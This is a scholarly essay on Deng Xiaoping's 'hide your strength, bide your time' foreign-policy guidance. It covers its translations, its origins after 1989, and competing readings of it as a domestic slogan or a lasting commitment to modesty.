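# "Hide your strength, bide your time": China's low-profile guidance as a strategy of deferral, and whether an AI leader could follow it

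## What the phrase says and the situation it answered

*Taoguang yanghui* (韬光养晦) is a Chinese phrase for the cautious foreign policy China followed after 1989. Most accounts credit it to Deng Xiaoping, who led China from 1978 into the early 1990s, and English readers usually see it translated as "hide your strength, bide your time". The policy, more neutrally called the low-profile guidance, meant keeping out of quarrels abroad while the economy grew at home. Historians and strategists still disagree about what Chinese leaders intended by it. It also raises the question of whether a state that leads its rivals in artificial intelligence could hold back in the same way, and whether anyone would believe it. The wording matters because the usual translations describe rather different conduct.

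### Four characters and their translations

Yang Wenchang (2011), a former Chinese diplomat, explains in the newspaper column *Diplomatic words of wisdom* that *taoguang* means to hide brightness and *yanghui* means to nourish obscurity. Zhang Qingmin (2009), a political scientist at Peking University, writes in *The Meaning and Significance of the "Taoguang Yanghui, Yousuo Zuowei" Policy* that *taoguang* originally meant covering up one's reputation and talent, and *yanghui* meant living in retirement. He adds that most Chinese people did not know the phrase before it became associated with foreign policy.

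The phrase began as advice for individuals. Zhu Weilie (2010), in *On Diplomatic Strategy of "Keeping a Low Profile and Taking a Proactive Role When Feasible"*, traces the idiom to an 1893 preface in which the reformer Zheng Guanying, citing his age and modest ability, wrote that he meant to withdraw and cultivate himself. Zhu distinguishes a retiring use, in which a person hides to escape harm or enmity, from a more worldly one, in which talent is like jade that lies in the earth until its day comes. He thinks Deng had the worldly use in mind. Zhu's account is sympathetic, but even it includes some waiting. Wiktionary's entry for *韜光養晦* does too, giving both "to hide one's talents" and to bide one's time in obscurity until the right opportunity.

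Chinese officials prefer to translate the phrase as "keep a low profile". The Pentagon's 2002 report on Chinese military power, according to Zhu, treated it as a means of strategic deception, and the 2006 edition translated it as hiding capacities and biding time. A former Syrian ambassador to Beijing went further in a 2005 book, translating it as delay and avoidance until the moment for a counterattack, although he expected the counterattack to come through diplomacy and economic success. Yang recalls a senior American diplomat telling him that China was hiding a bright blade under the table. Chas Freeman, the American interpreter on Richard Nixon's 1972 trip to China, gave a milder translation, telling Zhang that the right English was "do not show off".

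Keeping a low profile and biding one's time differ mostly in what they imply about the future. A country can keep a low profile forever as a matter of manners, but biding its time implies that the waiting will end and that the hiding serves some later purpose. Zhang thinks Deng did not mean to hint at a later counterblow, but he concedes that hiding one's ability has no strategic point by itself, and that the phrase describes a strategy only when the waiting is added. Zhu complains that both Chinese and foreign writers confuse the phrase with the legend of Gou Jian, a king of the fifth century BC who slept on brushwood and tasted gall to remind himself of his defeat, and who eventually destroyed the state that had beaten him. Zhu objects that Gou Jian wanted revenge by war, while China wants peace and trade.

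### What China faced between 1989 and 1992

In April 1989 students began to gather in Beijing after the death of Hu Yaobang, a reforming party leader whose colleagues had forced him out two years before. The protests filled Tiananmen Square for weeks while the leadership split over how to respond, and a visit by Mikhail Gorbachev in May drew international press coverage. On the night of 3 June the army moved into the centre of the city and killed hundreds of people. President George H. W. Bush froze arms sales and suspended military visits within two days. The European Community joined him later that month, and the Group of Seven large industrial democracies did so in July. As Zhang describes it, nearly all contact between China and the major Western governments stopped, promised money did not arrive, and trade and economic agreements were not carried out.

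Deng responded by rejecting foreign pressure while seeking better relations. In talks printed in *Selected Works of Deng Xiaoping Volume III* (Deng, 1994), the official English edition, he told a Japanese delegation on 1 December 1989 that the Chinese would never yield to outside pressure. Nine days later he told Bush's envoy, Brent Scowcroft, that China could not be a threat to the United States and that relations had to improve. In July 1990 he assured Pierre Trudeau, the former Canadian prime minister, that sanctions had hurt the economy only a little. He had good reason to play down the damage, so this is weak evidence of its extent. But international pressure on China was in fact easing. Japan signed a new grant agreement in December 1989 and decided to resume its loans the following July.

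The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and at the end of 1991 the Soviet Union dissolved. Party leaders in Beijing feared "peaceful evolution", their term for a Western effort to change socialist states from within. Yang Yang (2015), in *On the Diplomatic Strategy of "Taoguang Yanghui, Yousuo Zuowei" from a Security Perspective*, presents the guidance as a response to this threat. Deng told his successors in September 1989 that upheaval in the Soviet Union was inevitable and that the question was whether China's own banner would fall. In March 1990 he still expected a weakened Soviet Union to remain one pole of a multipolar world, so the cautious line took shape before he expected a single superpower.

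The Gulf War brought that superpower into view. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and in November the United Nations Security Council voted to authorise force. China, which could have vetoed the resolution, abstained. Zhang gives the official reasons, which were that Beijing opposed both the invasion and the use of arms to settle disputes. His Japanese translators add that the memoirs of James Lilley, then the American ambassador, hint at a bargain in which the Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, would get a meeting with Bush. Qian did meet him on 30 November.

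Deng also had opponents at home. Some in the party held that every foreign-owned factory brought in a little more capitalism. In Shanghai in early 1991 he complained that it was not enough for him alone to speak up for reform, and early in 1992, aged 87, he toured the south to argue for it in person. He said there that growth had carried the regime through June 1989. Two years earlier he had warned that a long spell of growth at four or five per cent would be a political problem as well as an economic one. The foreign policy follows fairly directly from this, since the party needed growth, growth needed foreign money and technology, and these would not come to a country that picked fights with the rich democracies. He told Trudeau that development required stability at home and peace abroad.

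### The longer formula

The four characters usually appear in a list of maxims that varies. On 4 September 1989 Deng gave the leadership only three: observe the situation coolly, hold our ground, and act calmly. The version Zhu calls complete has seven: observe calmly, secure our position, cope calmly, keep a low profile, be good at guarding one's clumsiness (be content to seem unclever), never take the lead, and get some things done. Qian Qichen used five at a Foreign Ministry symposium in December 1995, leaving out the maxims about guarding one's clumsiness and never taking the lead. Takahara Akio (2011), in *The Evolution of China's Foreign Policy Line*, counts the low profile among the basic features of Deng's diplomacy and notes that its wording changed from one period to another. Whether Deng himself added the four characters to the list is disputed.

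The last maxim, *yousuo zuowei*, pulls against the others. Deng supplied its substance on 24 December 1990, when he told party leaders that China could not simply do nothing in international affairs and ought to help build a new political and economic order. How much activity that allows nobody has ever fixed, and Zhang admits that in practice the boundary between lying low and getting things done is hard to find. Later leaders moved it:

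- 1989 to 1992, Deng Xiaoping: stay calm, hold our ground, do not take the lead.
- 1991, Jiang Zemin: the guidance is no sign of weakness, and its purpose is to avoid making enemies on every side. In 1995 he put more weight on getting some things done.
- From 2003, Hu Jintao: "peaceful rise", which officials soon changed to "peaceful development", and then "harmonious world". The effort to reassure other countries about China's growth had begun in the mid-1990s, under Jiang.
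- 2009, Hu Jintao: keep to the low profile and *actively* get some things done.
- 2013, Xi Jinping: *fenfa youwei*, "strive for achievement".

Scholars disagree about where in this list the low profile ended. Yamazaki (2018), in *A Re-examination of "Taoguang Yanghui" in Chinese Diplomacy*, cites some who date the end as early as 1996 and others who place it only in the late 2000s or under Xi.

### Four things a state might do

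A government that took the guidance seriously could do any of four things, and it could do one without the others.

Deng's own talks give little support to what "hide your strength" suggests, which is concealing capabilities so that rivals underrate them. In April 1990 he volunteered to a Thai businessman that China made 60 million tons of iron and steel a year, launched satellites with a high rate of success, and would before long be an economic power as well as a political one. He did tell colleagues not to boast, but that is a much weaker instruction than hiding.

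A state can let rivals count every ship it has and still mislead them about what the ships are for. Zhang reports that a senior figure in Chinese diplomacy once explained the phrase with a story from the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. The defeated warlord Liu Bei takes shelter with his rival Cao Cao and grows vegetables in the back garden to seem unambitious. Over wine, Cao Cao remarks that the realm has only two heroes, Liu Bei and himself. Liu Bei drops his chopsticks in fright and blames a clap of thunder. Cao Cao gradually lowers his guard, and Liu Bei escapes and founds a kingdom. Cao Cao had judged his guest's ability correctly but lost sight of his ambition. Deng was fairly open about at least one ambition, though it was not a plan against any other country. In the December 1990 talk he said that China might rank among the first countries in overall strength in another 30 to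 50 years, and a Beijing publisher printed the remark in 1993.

China could decline leadership, and the record is plainest on this point. Some developing countries wanted China to lead them, and Deng refused outright in that same talk, calling the refusal a basic state policy. His reasons were that China was not strong enough and that a leader loses most of its initiative. The first reason lapses when a country grows strong, but the second might hold however strong it becomes, and much of the later argument about the guidance is over which reason was the real one. Zhang lists four refusals in practice: no confrontation, no enemies, no banner, no leadership. When American troops invaded Panama in December 1989, China's delegate condemned the invasion at the United Nations, but Beijing did not call on the peoples of the world to rise against imperialism, as it had over Cambodia in 1970. China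 also kept its distance from disputes where it had little influence, and abstained on the 1992 sanctions against Libya as it had on Iraq.

Last, the guidance could postpone disputes. Deng had already done this in 1978, when he proposed on a visit to Japan that the quarrel over the Senkaku islands, which China calls the Diaoyu, be left to a wiser generation. Postponement becomes deferral in the strict sense when a state puts off a settlement because it expects to be stronger later. Deng would not put off some matters. He pressed for reunification with Taiwan in September 1990, and he offered no concessions on one-party rule in exchange for an end to sanctions. He also saw a risk in waiting. He told the leadership in September 1989 that China's success would put the developed countries "all the more on guard", and his remedy was to stay friendly with them and not to criticise other countries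 without good reason.

Four competing accounts of the guidance rely on different items from this list. Yamazaki (2022) argues that the phrase was mainly a domestic slogan, which the Foreign Ministry and the party theorist Zheng Bijian promoted from the mid-1990s to restrain hardliners such as the army. Zhu and Yang Wenchang see a lasting habit of modesty, so China would continue to decline leadership even after it was no longer weak. The third account, which follows the Pentagon's reading, treats the low profile as cover while Beijing prepared to displace the United States. It requires that China concealed its aims, and concealed capabilities would support it. The fourth account holds that a weak state does best to put off its quarrels while it grows, which explains the policy without a secret plan.

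## The view that it was a slogan for domestic use

Most writers on the low-profile guidance assume that Deng laid it down around 1989 and that his successors carried it out. Amane Yamazaki, a researcher at the Canon Institute for Global Studies in Tokyo, doubts both claims in *The Rise of the Taoguang Yanghui in Chinese Diplomacy* (2022). He dates the campaign by the Foreign Ministry and Zheng Bijian against the hardliners mainly to 1996, and he thinks the phrase may never have been official policy. Li Yanming, another scholar writing in Japanese, had reached much the same conclusion in 2017. If they are right, the phrase is evidence about an argument inside the Chinese government, and much weaker evidence about what China intended towards the United States.

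### Why the mid-1990s

Much of the evidence in Yamazaki's 2018 article concerns timing. In 1995 and 1996, during a crisis over Taiwan, China showed that it was ready to use force. Its neighbours began to talk of a "China threat", while opinion at home favoured a hard line. The army and the Foreign Ministry had already quarrelled over how the territorial waters law of February 1992 should treat the Senkaku islands, and they now also disagreed about Taiwan and the United States. The Japanese scholar Okabe Tatsumi heard from a well-placed Chinese researcher that moderates and hardliners were fighting over foreign policy while Deng's health failed. That struggle would explain why Beijing preached peaceful coexistence and made shows of force in the same years.

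The ministry had to make concessions in negotiations. China was bargaining to enter the World Trade Organization, and it needed to repair relations with the United States and Japan, which had soured after the two countries redefined their alliance in 1996. Every concession exposed the diplomats to the charge of being soft. A maxim from Deng protected them from this charge because the army could not easily contradict him, and because the maxim was so vague that almost any compromise could pass as lying low. Adding "get some things done" answered the opposite complaint, that Chinese diplomacy was too passive. Yamazaki finds no record of Deng joining the two phrases. The earliest use of the pair he found in a database of Chinese journals is a 1994 article by Qu Xing, a professor at the Foreign Affairs College who later became an ambassador.

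Few people were better placed than Zheng Bijian to vouch for a saying of Deng's. He wrote speeches for Deng's southern tour of 1992, helped edit the third volume of the *Selected Works*, and was a deputy head of the party's Central Propaganda Department from 1992 to 1997. According to one story, Deng rejected drafts by any other writer. In December 1995, with Jiang Zemin in attendance, Zheng spoke at the Foreign Ministry's symposium on Deng's diplomatic thought, where Qian Qichen gave his five maxims. Zheng praised Deng for setting a wise strategic guideline of keeping a low profile and getting some things done.

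Yamazaki's best evidence is a comparison of two texts by Qian. In December 1994 Qian's entry on diplomacy in a dictionary of Deng's thought listed seven maxims, among them making friends widely and never taking the lead, but left out the low-profile phrase. A year later he included it in a speech, which was printed twice in 1996, and Chinese commentators soon treated it as the central maxim. In December 1996 Ding Guangen, the head of propaganda, told a party conference that Deng had put the guideline forward in answer to Western sanctions. The ministry's party study group followed in 1997 with an article crediting the maxims for China's escape from the crisis. Yang Wenchang, the diplomat who explained the four characters in his newspaper column, also attributed the pair to Deng in October 1999, when he was a vice foreign minister.

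Chinese diplomacy softened over the same period. From mid-1996 Beijing joined regional bodies more willingly, and in July Qian presented a "new security concept" at the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security meeting centred on the South-East Asian states. Outsiders usually read the concept as a criticism of American alliances. Yamazaki notes that it was also partly a way to restrain the army, and he thinks the low-profile phrase served the same purpose.

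Yamazaki's evidence consists of a motive and a change in vocabulary. He has no memorandum in which anyone at the ministry proposes the phrase as a check on the army, and he concedes that his evidence is circumstantial. The dictionary entry may show only that Qian thought the phrase unsuitable for print in 1994. Wang Jisi, a prominent Chinese scholar of international relations, holds that Deng meant the phrase for senior party officials and that few people knew it at first because it was so easy to misunderstand. Yamazaki answers that a government with something to hide would have kept the phrase quiet, whereas officials spread it freely from 1996. This counts against the view that the phrase was a secret instruction, but it doesn't show who first used it.

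### Who said what, 1989 to 1999

Many Chinese accounts name Deng's talk of 4 September 1989 as the source of the low-profile phrase. The published text has the three maxims about staying calm and holding one's ground, but the phrase does not appear there or anywhere else in *Selected Works*. The sentiment is still present in passages that Zhang quotes, where Deng told his colleagues that the more China developed, the more modest it should be, and that it should not say or do anything beyond its station.

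The talk of 24 December 1990, the source of "get some things done", also lacks the low-profile phrase, so quoting the two as a single saying of Deng's combines words from different occasions.

The only published text that has Deng using the phrase is an entry for April 1992 in the official chronology of his life, which the party's document research office issued in 2004. Writers who cite the entry usually date it to 28 April. Yamazaki gives the page but only the month, and places the remark during the southern tour. That cannot be right, because the published talks from the tour, Deng (1992), run from 18 January to 21 February. As translators usually render the remark, Deng said that if China worked on quietly for some more years it would carry more weight in the world. In the only sentence with the phrase that can be attributed to him, then, Deng describes the low profile as a stage on the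 way to greater influence. The editors compiled the chronology after officials had been crediting him with the phrase for a decade, and Yamazaki reports that some scholars doubt he ever used it.

Other people put the phrase in his mouth, or the party's, before April 1992:

| Date | What was reported | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| About the end of 1989 | A Foreign Ministry review of the year quotes 24 characters from Deng, including the phrase | Chen Youwei, a former diplomat, in a book of 1999; Yamazaki could not obtain the review |
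| May 1991 | The party centre has put forward the phrase together with "be good at guarding one's clumsiness" | A writer connected with the Wuhan party school; another publication that month credits Deng |
| June 1991 | The phrase is among Deng's recent judgements on the world situation | Zheng Bijian, in a talk printed in his collected essays of 2005 |
| July 1991 | Jiang Zemin uses the phrase in a speech | Zhu Weilie, in a newspaper article of 2010; Jiang's *Selected Works* omit the likeliest speech |
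| September 1991 | Deng is said to have used the phrase | *The New York Times*, briefly |
| November 1991 | Deng gave a 24-character version early that year | *The Mirror*, a Hong Kong magazine |
| Early 1992 | Central Propaganda Department instructions to the press include the phrase | Nishikura Kazuyoshi, a Japanese scholar who says he obtained the document |

Several of these reports are late or rest on documents that nobody else has seen, but the items from May, September and November 1991 were in print at the time. The Wuhan writer and the Hong Kong magazine both pair the low profile with guarding one's clumsiness, a maxim that Qian left out in 1995. The same maxim appears under Deng's name on the back cover of *China Can Say No*, a nationalist bestseller of 1996, so its publishers probably did not take the wording from Qian's speech, and an older party text seems to have been circulating.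 Yamazaki allows that the party may have issued some kind of notice in the spring of 1991. The book is also awkward for him because, if the ministry was promoting the phrase to quieten nationalists, it is odd that nationalists printed it on their cover.

Jiang's *Selected Works* contain the phrase once, in an August 1998 speech to the ninth conference of China's ambassadors, where he used both halves of the pair to describe Deng's line on foreign affairs. The American scholar Rush Doshi has since used Jiang's speeches to help argue that China was hiding a larger plan. Some accounts say Jiang gave the ambassadors the five maxims in 1999, but they also call the occasion the ninth conference, so they are probably describing the 1998 speech with the wrong year. Jiang did not use the phrase in his memorial address for Deng in February 1997, where a mention would have been natural if everyone had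 regarded it as Deng's great legacy in diplomacy.

Popular reference works sometimes credit Jiang with the wording, citing the American scholar David Shambaugh. The claim seems plausible because Deng's published talks do not contain the wording and Jiang did recite the list in its familiar form. But Qian had already recited it in 1995, and even the unconfirmed speech of July 1991 came two months after writers in China had credited the phrase to Deng and to the party centre. Jiang was also in a poor position to set foreign policy in those years. *Selected Works* shows Deng still receiving foreign envoys after his retirement, and *Foreign Policy of the Post-Jiang Zemin Era*, a chapter in a Japanese volume on the leadership that emerged in 2002, finds that Deng and other party elders carried out the guidance in practice. In 1989 Jiang did not yet sit on the party's leading group for foreign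 affairs. The accounts that credit Jiang often add that Deng said something similar on his southern tour, about working for some years without drawing attention. That is very likely the April 1992 remark, in a translation that dropped the four characters.

The attribution to Deng is only partly supported. He probably used the phrase with colleagues by early 1991, and the official chronology records him using it in 1992. Nothing in the text of his September 1989 talk supports the claim that he announced it then. Others joined it to "get some things done", and Qian and Zheng made it famous. Zhang, writing in 2009, found no public record of when or in what circumstances Deng first put the guidance forward, and considered Qian's 1995 speech the most authoritative source for it.

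### Whether it was official

Yamazaki's claim that the low profile was never official policy depends on what counts as official. The phrase does not appear in party congress documents or in any yearbook the Foreign Ministry has published since 1987. Hu Jintao did not use it in his 2004 speech on the centenary of Deng's birth. He used it in August 2006 at a foreign affairs conference that the whole Politburo Standing Committee attended, but the state news agency, Xinhua, left it out of its report. The press omitted it again in 2009, when Hu revised the formula. Readers in China could confirm what he had said only when his *Selected Works* appeared in 2016. Yamazaki suggests that the leadership feared both alarming foreigners and looking passive to a nationalist public.

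Inside the party the phrase had more standing than this suggests. Liu Huaqiu, who ran the foreign affairs offices of both the party and the State Council, wrote in 2002 that China "must adhere to the 16-word Directive". *Foreign Policy of the Post-Jiang Zemin Era* uses that name for a version of the guidance that includes the low profile. The party's foreign affairs office spent about six months preparing the 2006 conference, so Hu used the phrase there deliberately. Yamazaki points out that the head of that office, Dai Bingguo, was in practice also running the Foreign Ministry. Dai's dual role helps explain how the phrase got into the speech, but Hu chose to deliver it, and to an audience far wider than the diplomats. The phrase is better described as internal guidance that leaders preferred not to advertise than as "official doctrine" or a "slogan".

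The censorship counts against the idea that the phrase was a tool for restraining hardliners. Generals who attended the conference would have heard it, but newspaper readers would not, and by Yamazaki's own account much of the pressure on the ministry came from the public. By 2006, even the party's general secretary could no longer rely on Deng's name to avoid looking weak.

Speakers also treated the wording loosely. The lists run to 20, 24 or 32 characters depending on the speaker, and the order of the maxims varies. Yamazaki concludes that officials shaped the formula to suit themselves and cared little about Deng's exact words. He warns scholars against using a politician's phrase as a tool of analysis, because they may end up repeating propaganda. The warning applies to anyone who infers China's aims from the dictionary meaning of "hide" and "nourish obscurity". An official who needed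 a short, respectable idiom for patience might have chosen this one without considering what it implied about concealment.

### Conduct before the name

Even so, China behaved for several years before 1995 in roughly the way the phrase describes. Besides the abstentions at the United Nations, Zhang lists several examples of quiet accommodation. When communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, Beijing declared that it respected the choice of each country's people and kept up normal relations with the new governments, although in the 1960s it had attacked the Soviet Union for betraying socialism. It waited to recognise the three Baltic states until Moscow had done so, then moved quickly, partly to keep Taiwan from establishing ties first. It opened relations with South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Israel and Singapore, and restored them with Indonesia. It stated its position on the wars in the former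 Yugoslavia and later Chechnya but then stayed out of them, because it had little influence over either.

Zhang sorts these cases under headings much like those in Qu Xing's 1994 article, which came from the same circle of diplomats that Yamazaki suspects of manufacturing the slogan. His headings are therefore poor evidence that anyone was following a plan at the time. The events themselves are another matter, and so is a lecture that Qian gave at the Central Party School in September 1992, three years before the symposium. As *Foreign Policy of the Post-Jiang Zemin Era* relates it, Qian told his audience that socialism was in a slump and that the United States was the only superpower. He proposed that China should:

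- pursue relations with as many countries as possible, without regard to ideology, including cooperation with the United States and friendship with its neighbours
- secure friendly surroundings for economic growth, by joining regional organisations and opening its market
- keep a balance among China, the United States and Japan, partly by exploiting differences between the other two.

According to the chapter, China kept to these directions through the 1990s, and Qian credited the 16-word directive with getting the country through the crisis, though that may be the chapter's name for it rather than his. His programme overlaps a great deal with what people later meant by the low profile, but it also includes the rather immodest idea of playing Washington and Tokyo off against each other.

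A government can follow a strategy before anyone has named it, but a pattern of cautious acts is not enough to show that it did. A country under sanctions, with few friends and little leverage, might repeatedly abstain from votes simply because abstaining was easiest each time. To call this a strategy, we would want evidence that the leaders gave the reason in advance and stuck to it when it hurt them. Deng's talks of 1989 and 1990 are quite good evidence that they gave the reason in advance.

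The record is mixed on whether the guidance restrained China. Deng had always excluded Taiwan from the disputes he would put off, so the crisis of 1995 and 1996 does not count for much against him. The 1992 law on territorial waters is harder to reconcile with restraint. It listed the Senkaku islands as Chinese, fourteen years after Deng had proposed leaving the matter to a wiser generation. He was still the most powerful man in China, and the sanctions had barely lifted. China later made threatening moves in the South China Sea as well. Diplomats presumably needed a slogan in 1996 because restraint was failing. This part of the record supports Yamazaki's view.

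Yamazaki's account also complicates the dating of the low-profile period. Some Japanese historians place it from 1989 to 1996, when China avoided attention and concentrated on growth. According to Yamazaki, the phrase became prominent only as that period ended, and it served the more sociable diplomacy that followed, with its regional forums and partnerships. The phrase has thus come to cover both China's caution while under sanctions and its later effort to reassure its neighbours. Yamazaki explains the second policy well but says little about the first.

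The two explanations are compatible. A ministry can use a leader's maxim against the army and still believe it, and the maxim would have had less force if it had contradicted what people remembered of him. The ministry's reasons for repeating the phrase in 1996 do not show what Deng's reasons for the policy were in 1989. Yamazaki's evidence does rule out the idea that Deng handed down a written four-character doctrine that every part of the government then obeyed.

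Zhang does not call the low profile a strategy, even in the years when China plainly followed it. In his usage, a strategy has a definite goal and identifies whom to join and whom to oppose, as Mao's policy of leaning to the Soviet side did. The low profile had no such goal and did not identify friends or opponents. He regards it as Deng's personal way of handling problems. Deng led China for years without taking its highest posts and made only eight trips abroad after 1978. Zhang thinks the low profile became steadily rarer in Chinese diplomacy after Deng's leadership ended.

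## The view that it meant lasting modesty

Chinese diplomats and officials have mostly argued that China should keep a low profile even after Deng, though it had little reason to if the low profile was simply his way of handling problems. They read "hide your strength, bide your time" as advice to be modest and attend to one's own development, which they think suits a strong country as well as a weak one. On this reading, China was never hiding anything while it waited for a second stage.

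### The diplomats' case

Yang Wenchang wrote his newspaper column in October 2011, when he was president of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, a body that deals with foreign politicians and retired officials. The American diplomat in his story knew the saying about the hidden blade and asked, "when are you going to display it to the United States?" Yang took the question as a sign of how badly foreigners had misread Deng. He wrote that Deng had not meant the guidance as "a provisional stand".

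Yang also answers two objections from inside China. Some people said that China was no longer weak and could stop lying low. He replies that the guidance applies in favorable conditions as much as in adverse ones. Others thought a low profile was an excuse for doing nothing, and he answers them by quoting Hu Jintao's revised formula of July 2009.

Yang later gives a different kind of reason, writing that the policy will be long term because China has a huge population and a low income per head. This is hard to reconcile with the remark about sails, which treats modesty as a matter of character with no end date. If China is modest because it is poor, the modesty should end when the poverty does, so the American could have accepted this argument and still asked his question.

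The fullest official statement had come ten months earlier from Dai Bingguo, then the state councillor in charge of diplomacy, who had run the party's foreign affairs office when Hu used the phrase in 2006. In *Adhere to the Path of Peaceful Development*, Dai (2010) wrote that some people misread the idiom and treat China's talk of peaceful development as a smokescreen until it is strong enough to act. He called this "groundless suspicion". He wrote that Deng had meant that China should be modest and prudent, should not serve as anyone's leader or standard-bearer, and should not seek expansion or hegemony. Dai said that there was no hidden agenda and that the policy would not change in a hundred years or a thousand.

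Dai's three arguments for this vary widely in strength. The historical one is weak. He says China never sought expansion even when it produced 30 per cent of the world's output, and that its territory is basically what it was two thousand years ago. But the Qing emperors took Taiwan in 1683 and conquered what is now Xinjiang in the 1750s.

His argument from poverty is sounder on the facts. China's income per head was about $3,800, roughly 104th in the world, and 150 million people lived on less than a dollar a day. Dai seems to expect such figures to improve, because he adds that China would still be a developing country even if it became stronger, and that its quality of life would lag even if its income caught up. That makes poverty an excuse China could use however rich it became, which is convenient but not very persuasive.

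Only the argument from trade offers a reason for modesty that could last. Dai writes that the more developed China becomes, the more it needs to cooperate with other countries and the more it needs a peaceful and stable world. If he is right, growth strengthens China's reason for restraint, whether or not its leaders are virtuous. But growth also makes other countries depend on China. A large buyer and lender can risk quarrels that a small one cannot, and it is hard to predict from the volume of trade whether its leaders will feel more exposed or more powerful.

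When the Foreign Ministry released Dai's essay, China was under criticism for its reaction to an American and South Korean naval exercise in the Yellow Sea and for its conduct in the disputes over the South and East China Seas. Analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post's *We don't want to replace US, says Dai Bingguo* thought he was writing for Washington and for anxious neighbours. He repeated the message in September 2011, when the government issued a white paper on peaceful development, and *China Is Committed to the Path of Peaceful Development* (Dai, 2011) called that path a strategic choice. Years later, in a speech printed by Peking University (Dai, 2018), he told an American audience to feel at ease about China, eat well, sleep well and raise their children well. The repetition shows that Beijing wanted people to believe the message, but it is little evidence that the message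 was sincere, since a government with hostile plans could easily say the same things.

### Whether the words imply waiting

None of the four Chinese characters means "time" or "wait". Xiong Guangkai, a retired general and former deputy chief of the army's general staff, stressed this. In *The Strategic Significance of the Translation of Taoguang Yanghui*, Xiong (2010) counts six Pentagon reports that repeated the wording "bide our time" after it first appeared in the 2002 report. On a visit to the United States in 2006, he warned Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, both former secretaries of state, that the mistranslation could lead to strategic misjudgement.

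Xiong acknowledges that Chinese publishers contributed to what he considers a misreading. A Chinese–English dictionary published by a leading Beijing press in 2006 translated the phrase as "hide one's capabilities and bide one's time", almost exactly the Pentagon's version. A bilingual book of Chinese wisdom from the state-run Foreign Languages Press went further in 2007, explaining the phrase as a temporary retirement "to bide one's time before going on the offensive". Xiong, like Zhu Weilie, blames confusion with the story of Gou Jian. If it was a mistake, it was an easy one for educated Chinese editors to make, and they had no interest in alarming anyone.

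He prefers the sixth edition of *Cihai*, a standard Chinese reference work, which first included the phrase in September 2009 and defined it as hiding one's talents and not letting them show. But the chief editor was Chen Zhili, a former state councillor, and the edition appeared while officials were already complaining about foreign translations. A definition from 2009 is weak evidence of how Deng's colleagues understood the phrase around 1990.

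Older usage is better evidence, and it partly supports the diplomats. Yang traces *taoguang* to Xiao Tong, a sixth-century prince, who used it to describe sages withdrawing from public life. Xiao Tong was introducing the poems of Tao Yuanming, who was not biding his time, since he had given up an official post to farm and never went back. Yang says *yanghui* came into use under the Song dynasty, between the tenth and thirteenth centuries, for self-cultivation "in pursuit of accomplishment". That meaning is less retiring, and Yang himself writes of diligent effort towards far-sighted goals.

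Zheng Guanying, whose preface Zhu takes as the idiom's source, gives mixed support to the view that it meant lasting modesty. Zhu lists the enterprises Zheng helped to manage, including a shipping company, a telegraph office and an ironworks. Zheng wanted China to protect its merchants with tariffs, and thought commercial war should come first and military war last. Zhu thinks Zheng kept his ambitions in retirement but had concluded that it was better to pursue them quietly.

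The classical texts that Yang and Zhu cite mention no revenge and no enemy, so they do not support reading the phrase as a hidden blade. But they also do not show that a modest person has no purpose, and any purpose raises the question of what happens once it is achieved. Xiong denies that China was waiting for a chance to strike, but he unintentionally gives it such a purpose when he says it was using a period of opportunity to pursue a publicly stated goal, the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation".

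### The remark of 1992 and the pledge on hegemony

Deng's reported remark of April 1992 about working quietly for some more years is also hard to read as permanent advice. Anyone who agrees with Yamazaki that Deng may never have used the phrase can set the remark aside, but the diplomats can't, because their case rests on Deng's authority.

Their best reply is to admit that there was a later stage and to ask what Deng said about it. In the remark, he predicts that China will gain influence, but he doesn't say that it will then stop being modest. He made a separate promise that China would never seek hegemony, even after it had grown strong. In 1974, fifteen years before the sanctions, he told the United Nations that if China ever did so, the people of the world should expose it, oppose it and overthrow it. Dai quotes this and adds that other countries can hold China to account. Deng repeated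 the promise in December 1990, in the talk where he refused to lead the developing countries. The promise would be pointless if he had been thinking only of a weak China, and it covers exactly the period the American diplomat was asking about.

This is a reasonable account of the texts, and it doesn't require China to have had a secret aim. It leaves two problems. The first is that "hegemony" in Chinese political language usually means bullying and domination, so a country could become the strongest in the world and still sincerely say that it was not a hegemon. Dai makes the word somewhat more specific by promising that China will not compete for leadership in its region or follow a "Monroe Doctrine", the nineteenth-century American policy of keeping European powers out of the Americas. But a few sentences later he makes much the same complaint that a Monroe Doctrine would begin with, objecting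 to other countries' military exercises in the waters near China and hoping that what they do "at our gate" is well intentioned.

The other problem is that opposing hegemony commits China to resist other countries' dominance as well as to forgo its own. Dai points out that China has written the principle into both its state and party constitutions, and he doubts that any other large country has done the same. For most of the 1970s Beijing applied the word "hegemony" to the Soviet Union, and later usually to the United States. China could keep the promise while working to reduce American power in Asia.

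Barry Buzan, a British scholar of international relations, gives the view a more secular form. Avery Goldstein, an American scholar, had described China's reassuring diplomacy as a transitional strategy for getting through some decades of weakness, and thought that what followed was too far off to predict. Buzan (2014), in *The logic and contradictions of 'peaceful rise/development' as China's grand strategy*, sees no reason to presuppose that it is transitional. Beijing put economic growth first and concluded that this required stability abroad, so its commitment to peaceful development was "instrumental, but deep". A policy adopted as a means can last a very long time if the need for it does. Buzan also allows a state's moral purpose to shape its strategy, while Goldstein's emphasis on the balance of power leaves little room for this. These points show that a policy need not be temporary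 because it is useful, but they do not show that this one would last.

### The Chinese debate of 2008 to 2011

Chinese scholars had argued over the phrase for years before Yang and Dai wrote. Zhu cites Ye Zicheng, who in 2002 thought it best to stop using the phrase because it reminded people of Gou Jian and Liu Bei. Zhu also cites a 2004 article that treats the guidance as an ostrich policy in the face of American containment. The 2008 financial crisis made the argument more urgent because it damaged the rich democracies while China kept growing.

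In November 2010 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close links to the party and the state, held a roundtable on the global strategic environment. China Analysis' *China debates its global strategy* (2011) reports that the discussion was really about China's own strategy, and that opinions varied widely. The discussion opened and closed with talk of Western decline. One participant, from a university with military sponsors, expected a second financial crisis and compared that year's G20 summit with the London Economic Conference of 1933, which ended in recriminations.

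Takahara describes the two camps in 2011. Those who wanted to keep the low profile said that China had overtaken Japan in total output but was still a developing country by income per head. They tended to agree with people who wanted to be stern with North Korea over its nuclear weapons and to silence the generals whose bold remarks in the media were spoiling China's image. The other camp said that China was now driving the world economy and that China's time had come. Sympathisers of this camp wanted forces that could protect Chinese interests overseas, and more support for North Korea as a buffer.

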